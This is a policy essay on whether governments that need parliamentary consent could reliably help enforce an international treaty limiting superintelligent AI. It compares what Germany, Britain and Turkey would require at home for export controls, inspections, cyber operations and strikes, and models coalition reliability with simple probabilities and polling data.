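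The rivals would start with espionage and covert tampering, such as corrupting a model's training data. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building the data centre underground, since construction might take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

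Any one rival that feels threatened can enforce limits on AI by itself, so no coalition has to vote. A partner's domestic veto would matter only if that rival needed the partner's territory, forces or intelligence. The rival's own need for consent at home could still affect how well it deters others. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but a government that needs a parliamentary vote cannot convincingly threaten an air strike if its parliament looks likely to refuse.

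The balance may also be fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the objection that it requires states to be able to see and reach rivals' projects. Those projects' security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments. Projects are easy to see today because they need many thousands of advanced chips. If that changed, states would depend more on shared intelligence and inspections, and therefore on partners.

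### The domestic gate for each task

A country helping to enforce limits on AI might never be asked to send troops. The table shows what seven likely tasks would require at home in the three countries whose rules differ most clearly.

| Task | Germany | Britain | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | EU rules or a government ordinance | Ministerial order | Government decision |
| Sanctions | Unanimous decision by EU governments | Ministerial regulations, often with a later vote | Government decision |
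| Sharing intelligence | No vote, unless soldiers help direct combat | Ministers' authority | Government decision |
| Inspections | Bundestag's consent to the treaty; laws on access | Commons can block ratification; laws on access | Parliament's consent to the treaty |
| Cyber operations | Unsettled for the armed forces | Ministers' authority | Probably no vote if run from Turkey |
| Lending bases | Probably no vote, but untested | Ministers' authority | Vote under Article 92 |
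| Strikes | Prior vote and a lawful purpose | Convention of prior debate, with exceptions | Vote under Article 92 |

Fifteen of the 21 entries normally involve no vote on a military deployment. German strikes, Turkish strikes and the use of Turkish bases clearly involve one. German cyber operations, the use of German bases and British strikes are open to dispute.

Export controls are the easiest task to start. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. It did so by administrative action. Turkey's government likewise suspended trade with Israel in May 2024, a step that involved no military deployment for parliament to authorise.

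Germany normally imposes sanctions through the EU, where any one of the 27 member governments can block a new measure for all of them. British ministers can issue sanctions regulations at once, but many lapse unless both Houses approve them within 28 days. MPs therefore have a firmer legal right to vote on freezing a foreign company's assets than on military action such as bombing its data centre.

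In most cases, ministers would decide whether to share intelligence under the laws that govern their agencies. MIRI's draft treaty encourages members to help detect projects in non-member countries but does not require it. In Germany, the Bundestag might have to vote if soldiers supplied information that guided an attack, as the AWACS crews over Turkey could have done in 2003.

Under the draft, a member must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for a challenge inspection, which is too little time for a legislature to debate each visit. Legislatures would therefore have to approve the treaty and pass any laws needed to enter private data centres well before the first inspection. The draft limits such visits to 20 a year in each country and requires inspectors acceptable to both the accuser and the accused. These conditions may make ratification easier, but they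 would also slow the search for hidden chips.

### Cyber operations and the Bundestag

German law leaves it unclear whether a military cyber operation counts as an armed deployment. The Parliamentary Participation Act covers only the armed forces, so sabotage by the civilian foreign intelligence service would not require a mandate under it. The service would still need its own legal authority.

If soldiers at a base in Germany instead corrupted a foreign project's training data, ministers could argue that nobody had gone abroad or carried a weapon, and that the only result was an AI model that performed worse than expected. The Act refers to deployments abroad, and a covert operation like this might never lead to fighting.

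The argument for a vote rests on the Federal Constitutional Court's 2008 judgment on the AWACS flights, which required consent for unarmed aircraft because their crews could expect to be drawn into armed conflict. That test comes from the constitution, not the Act, so the word "abroad" in the Act might not determine whether a vote is required.

The operation's expected effect would probably decide the case. Soldiers who shut down a data centre's cooling and destroyed its chips would achieve much the same result as a missile, and the target state might answer with force. The openness that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would make a vote harder to avoid. If governments had publicly agreed that air strikes come after open cyber attacks, opposition members could cite this to argue that the operation might lead to armed conflict.

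A vote could also defeat the purpose of the operation, because a public motion would give the target time to disconnect its systems. Ministers could try the emergency procedure, but in 2008 the judges did not treat a danger that had grown over weeks as an emergency, and training a large model takes weeks or months. The exception for rescue missions would not apply. A German government that wanted to sabotage an AI project would have good reason to use its intelligence service or leave the work to an ally.

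British ministers would face less difficulty. The National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence staff, acts on their authority, and the convention of prior parliamentary debate developed from votes on troops and air strikes.

### Bases, seizures and strikes

A Turkish government that joined MIRI's draft treaty would probably still need a parliamentary vote on bases or strikes. Article 92 of Turkey's constitution waives the vote for action that a treaty requires, but the draft permits Protective Actions ("may") without requiring them. A member can meet its duty under Article I by not impeding them, so parliament could refuse to take part without putting Turkey in breach.

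In Britain the same treaty could weaken Parliament's position. Article XII presents Protective Actions as self-defence, which "may require pre-emptive actions". Keir Starmer argued in March 2026 that defensive action needs no vote. A prime minister who agreed with him could cite the treaty to argue that bombing a data centre was defensive, and MPs who had allowed its ratification would find it awkward to object.

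A German chancellor would need both a parliamentary vote and a lawful purpose. Boarding a ship to seize chips would also require a mandate, as the Irini mission does. The coalition in MIRI's draft only partly fits the constitutional definition of a collective security system. It would have rules and an organisation, but the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, contain no general promise by members to keep the peace with one another.

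The claim of self-defence is open to challenge in all three countries. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The proposal by Amadori and colleagues has the same problem, because a coalition cannot change the Charter by declaring certain research equivalent to an attack. Members could promise not to call each other's strikes aggression, but a country that never joined could still call them that. The German court reviews a mission's purpose leniently, so this objection might matter most to members of the Bundestag deciding how to vote.

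How often a partner faced such a decision would depend partly on who led enforcement. The United States or China could strike with its own forces and might need only a base from a partner. A coalition of middle powers would have to use its members' forces, including those of countries whose parliaments must consent. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will break any treaty that lacks the threat of force. Amadori and colleagues think economic pressure might be enough if the coalition forms early, before any superpower believes it is close to ASI.

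## How far partners bound by domestic consent could enforce AI limits

No government has yet asked its parliament to approve force against an AI project, so judgements about how reliable partners would be rest mostly on wars fought for other reasons. Those wars are a better guide to some difficulties than to others.

### Time and secrecy

MIRI's draft treaty sets deadlines of 36 hours and five days for an accused government's reply, but none for a strike. The deadlines still show how quickly its drafters expect events to move, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long.

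Some parliaments have worked almost as fast. Turkey's parliament voted five days after the cabinet signed its motion in 2003, and Bulgaria's took five days to decide on the American request for an air base in July 2026. The Bundestag approved the mission against Islamic State three weeks after the Paris attacks in 2015. If ministers tabled a motion on the day of the complaint, the faster parliaments could vote just as the accused government's explanation was due, though many members would want to read it first. At the Bundestag's pace, the vote would come 16 days after the explanation was due.

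Training takes weeks or months, so this delay matters less if the coalition spots the project early. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects that even if AI systems began to speed up AI research themselves, a rival would probably have time to notice and respond, although an algorithmic breakthrough could take it by surprise. If so, a three-week vote would reduce the time available to respond but still leave enough to act. The wars are evidence only of how long votes take, and the rest is inferred from how companies train AI today.

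Secrecy is a harder problem. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations aimed at AI development could remain covert, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish. A partner that must vote in public loses that protection. Closed sessions help only a little, because the public still knows what is being debated. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated near Turkey's parliament on the day it debated the American request in private. Partners with a parliamentary veto are therefore poorly suited to carrying out sabotage, but publicity does less harm to an embargo or an openly threatened strike.

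### Evidence and legal grounds

In 2013 British MPs could watch videos of poisoned Syrians and read reports from the hospitals that treated them, whereas evidence about an AI project would be data such as chip shipments, electricity use and training records. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so monitors would have to intrude on a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

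Much of the evidence would also reach partners second-hand. Intelligence services commonly follow a "third party rule", which bars a government from sharing an ally's information without permission, potentially even with its own oversight bodies. Scher and colleagues suggest that their coalition could adapt such practices. Their draft guarantees only the United States and China full access to its monitoring data. A Dutch or German minister might therefore have to ask members of parliament to vote based on evidence that none of them had seen in full.

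The draft's limit on training offers a simpler test, which is whether a model took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that many, so members could object that a forbidden project was no bigger than models people had been using for years.

If a government refused to admit inspectors within 24 hours, people could understand the violation without technical knowledge, but the refusal would not prove that a dangerous project existed. Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors led to a bombing campaign in 1998, but the forces that occupied the country in 2003 found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

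Parliaments have been more willing to approve force when the legal case for it was stronger. The House of Commons backed strikes on Libya after the UN Security Council had authorised them, but refused to back action in Syria without such authorisation. Bombing a data centre before anyone had been attacked would probably be at least as controversial as action in Syria. The Security Council might authorise a strike on a small country whose AI project alarmed all five permanent members, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

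Partners would therefore be considerably more reliable against a small state than against either of the leading AI powers. This too is inferred from other wars, but the comparison is fairly close, because Turkish and British members argued over much the same question of whether force could be legitimate without the council's approval.

### Retaliation and dependence on AI services

Iraq, Syria, Libya and Iran had no nuclear weapons when these parliaments and governments decided whether to join action against them, so the cases offer little guidance on a target that has them. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that advanced AI will not remove the danger of nuclear retaliation. He thinks no state could rely on AI to destroy a well-prepared rival's weapons in a first strike, or to stop all of them in flight.

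Delaney estimates only about a 60 per cent chance that China would delay an American project by six months or more through attacks, even if it expected American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. One reason is fear of escalation. A parliament in a country without nuclear weapons would probably be even more cautious. Bulgaria's parliament approved the American refuelling aircraft despite Iranian threats, but it risked a conventional attack at worst.

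A target could also retaliate by cutting off AI services that a partner's hospitals, companies and armed forces rely on. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests that allies could protect their access to American AI by being able to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew it. But governments would also need consent at home to carry out that threat, and the Bundestag seems very unlikely to approve bombing an ally for withdrawing AI services. Copies of models that a country already held would keep working, though they might not replace everything it had lost.

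Dependence would weaken economic enforcement too. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". Parliaments don't always give in to economic pressure, as Turkey's showed when it failed to approve the American troops although $6 billion in aid depended on them. But its members accepted that loss to stay out of a conflict, whereas parliaments enforcing AI limits would have to accept losses to join one.

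### Partners who cannot be replaced

A coalition can find another country to host refuelling aircraft, but it cannot find another maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. According to Scher and colleagues, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for advanced processors. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need, and the leading ones are South Korean.

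Suppose that enforcement needs the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and that each has a 0.8 chance of consenting, independently of the others. The chance that all three consent is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Each would need about a 0.93 chance of consenting to bring the chance that all three consent up to 0.8. If enforcement instead needed any three of five partners, each with an independent 0.8 chance of consenting, the chance of getting enough partners would be about 0.94.

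The 0.51 figure applies to a task that fails if any one partner stays out, such as keeping a complete record of where new chips and chipmaking machines go. An embargo can succeed without every partner. In a simplified picture, a violator could buy finished chips from Taiwan or make its own with Dutch machines, but would need South Korean memory either way, so South Korea could block both routes alone. If it kept selling, Taiwan and the Netherlands would both have to refuse. With the same three partners, the chance of a successful embargo is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.8²), or about 0.93.

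The embargo is weaker than that picture suggests. Scher and colleagues point out that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, and an embargo does not remove chips that a violator already has. Still, dividing up tasks so that one partner's refusal would not make them fail would help a coalition about as much as making each partner far more dependable.

### Disputed evidence as a shared doubt

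These calculations all assume that the partners decide independently. But a dispute about the evidence would affect them all at once, because they would probably rely on the same few intelligence services and the same experts. They would also face the same unsettled questions about whether the project existed, whether it could produce ASI, and whether the result would be as dangerous as the accuser claimed.

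Sarah Kreps, in a collection written with colleagues, sees the main danger in a long period before advanced AI arrives, when states may be profoundly uncertain about their rivals' capabilities and intentions. Delaney adds that no definite point marks when a project becomes threatening enough to justify an attack. A state could enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step gave its rivals an obvious reason to act. This would be especially awkward for parliaments, because a motion for military action usually follows some event.

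Partners would also have reason to suspect the accuser, since the United States and China would each gain from halting the other's AI projects. Legislators who remembered the mistaken intelligence on Iraq would know to question the evidence, and a successful strike might destroy the records that could have shown whether the accusation was true.

In the earlier example, a shared doubt arose one time in five and cut each partner's chance of consent to 0.3. With the same figures, three irreplaceable partners would all consent 64 per cent of the time, which looks better than 51 per cent. But when the doubt arose, the chance of all three consenting would be 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent. A violator that could create doubt, perhaps by releasing misleading data, would have an easy defence against the whole coalition.

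Inspectors might reduce the danger, because their joint report would probably persuade more people than a rival company's warning. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69 per cent of American adults named AI researchers and international bodies among the sources they would trust most on AI safety. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But if the inspectors disagreed in public, their report would give every parliament the same reason to hesitate.

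### Polls on limits and on force

Most Americans want AI development to be slower or more tightly controlled. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten also wanted humans to keep AI under control. Later that month, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

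Support for stopping altogether varies far more from poll to poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options that month, 30 per cent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Yet 68 per cent of voters backed a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

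The options pollsters offer explain at least part of the difference. In June, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). They preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. A conditional limit was more popular than either a ban or no regulation, with 82 per cent agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they controlled it. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe and controllable.

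Americans also seem open to some of the measures a coalition would use. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported controls on AI exports to adversaries. Coordination with allies on standards was less popular, with 55 per cent in favour and 26 per cent against. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 adults on whom they would trust most to manage advanced AI. Multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular organisations, although the most common single answer was "none of the above".

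None of these polls asked about using force against a country that broke the limits, and no pollster appears to have published a national survey on that question by early December 2026. Support for limits does not imply support for enforcing them by force, since someone can want American companies to slow down and still oppose bombing a foreign data centre, or doubt that it would work.

Two polls on related subjects suggest that opinion could go either way. The Reagan Institute (2026) asked in June 2026, without mentioning AI, whether the United States did better to act decisively before threats grew or to show restraint. Restraint led by 49 per cent to 46, with 66 per cent of Democrats preferring it and 64 per cent of Republicans preferring decisive action. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 39 per cent of Americans supported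 developing AI weapons, but support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them first. Alarm about a rival's AI may therefore make more people want to match it.

All these respondents were American. They cannot show what Dutch, German or Turkish voters would tell their own representatives.

### The argument over deterrence

A government tempted to build ASI would weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Let G be the value of finishing the project, C the value of everything it would lose in a strike, and p the chance that the coalition strikes in time. The attempt looks worthwhile if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × C, or equivalently if G is more than p ÷ (1 − p) times C.

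If one state could strike alone and would do so with a probability of 0.9, a violation would be worthwhile only if the prize were more than nine times the loss from a strike. If a strike needed three partners, and the chance that all three would take part were 0.51, the prize would have to exceed the loss by only about 5 per cent. Delay further lowers the chance of a strike in time, because the project may finish while parliaments debate. On this argument, domestic vetoes encourage the violations that the coalition exists to prevent.

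The formula also shows that any deterrent has limits. A leader who expected ASI to bring lasting dominance might value the gain at a hundred times the loss.

Defenders of vetoes can answer that some alarms will be false. Suppose three alarms in ten are false, and parliamentary scrutiny stops 60 per cent of mistaken attacks but also 20 per cent of justified ones. For every ten alarms, the coalition would avoid 1.8 mistaken attacks and give up 1.4 justified ones. Someone who believes that a single missed project could kill everyone would reject that trade, but it looks much better to someone who expects poor evidence and a nuclear-armed target. Further polling or case studies will not settle that disagreement.

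Parliaments also probably cannot tell a false alarm from a real one. The Commons approved the invasion of Iraq on mistaken intelligence, then refused in 2013 to act on an assessment of Syria's chemical attack that has held up far better. Neither vote is good evidence that parliamentary scrutiny catches mistakes, though ministers may prepare a stronger case when they expect hostile questions.

A parliamentary veto may help more while a coalition is forming than after it exists. A small country that feared being drawn into a nuclear crisis would hesitate to join the United States and China in a treaty that allows military strikes, but it would risk less if its parliament kept the final say over its own forces. The Bundestag's vote reassured German politicians who distrusted missions abroad. If similar reassurance brought more countries into an AI treaty, the embargo would have fewer gaps.

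Approval can also make commitments last, which is the best argument for involving parliaments. Scher and colleagues think a halt to ASI might have to continue for decades. A country with four-year terms would hold about five general elections in 20 years. Spain left Iraq after its next election, whereas most countries whose main parties shared responsibility for Afghanistan stayed there for more than a decade. Broad approval of the commitment probably kept them there. A coalition could seek that approval when it ratified the treaty, without making every strike depend on a new vote.

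Scher and colleagues write that once world leaders grasp the threat from ASI, they will "likely be willing to take action", including limited military action. That may be true of leaders, but David Cameron wanted to act against Syria in 2013 and still lost the vote in Parliament. If the coalition needed countries whose parliaments have a veto, a majority of legislators in each would also have to be willing to act, before any disaster had made the danger plain. MIRI concedes that people could reasonably object that the threat is unclear, and hopes that it will become clear in time.

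Critics of enforcement by middle powers raise a different objection, that the target can press members one by one. It could offer one government continued access to its AI and threaten another with tariffs, and each would have reason to settle before the others did. Leicht complains that the plan for middle powers has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". The target might need to win over only one member if the coalition could not replace that member.

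Parliamentary vetoes can increase or reduce this danger. They give the target more people to lobby, as the Houthis' speaker tried to do in Egypt, and three votes would have reversed Turkey's decision in 2003. But ministers can't quietly trade away an embargo that parliament has written into law. Heavy penalties for leaving the coalition might also help, though they would make some countries less willing to join.

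### Two coalitions compared

One coalition design has five members and allows a strike only if all five consent when a crisis comes. In a second design, one or two states keep the ability to strike, and the other members have only economic and inspection duties, which their parliaments approve along with the treaty. Parts of MIRI's draft treaty resemble the second design. From the start, it bans most sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, so members need no new decision to stop selling when an outsider begins a forbidden project.

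The table gives each member of the first coalition an assumed 0.8 chance of consenting, rising to 0.95 for economic duties approved in advance. The 0.95 figure is a guess, since no study has measured how advance approval affects export controls.

| | Every member needed for a strike | Most members given economic and inspection duties |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions during the crisis | Consent from all five governments, with votes where parliaments require them | Few; a member that objects must act to stop its duties |
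| Chance that enough members take part | 0.33, with all five needed | 0.98, with any four of five needed |
| If members dispute the evidence | 0.002, if the doubt cuts each chance to 0.3 | Existing export controls continue unless members suspend them |
| If one member gives in to pressure | No strike | A weaker embargo, or a serious gap if the member is irreplaceable |
| Main weakness | Too uncertain to deter a determined violator | Cannot remove chips that a violator already has |

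The second coalition commits its members to less, but they are much more likely to follow through. If three members were irreplaceable for some task, the chance that all three took part would be 0.95³, or 0.86, compared with 0.51 for the first coalition. These smaller commitments could be enough against a small country with a secret data centre, because the embargo would limit the project's growth and the United States or China could strike without asking other members for forces, though it might still need a base.

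Neither coalition has a good way to respond if the violator is the United States or China. Either country could presumably use its seat on the Executive Council to block an inspection of itself. Five parliaments are very unlikely to approve an attack on a nuclear power that also supplies much of their AI. Members of the second coalition could still refuse to sell the violator machines and memory, at great cost to themselves.

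The first coalition has one clear advantage in that it would seldom attack by mistake. Members of the second would give economic support to a policy that a leading state might enforce by bombing, and under MIRI's draft they could not punish a measured strike they thought unwise. Parliaments that noticed this before ratification would probably demand a say over those strikes, which would bring back some of the delay the second design was meant to avoid.
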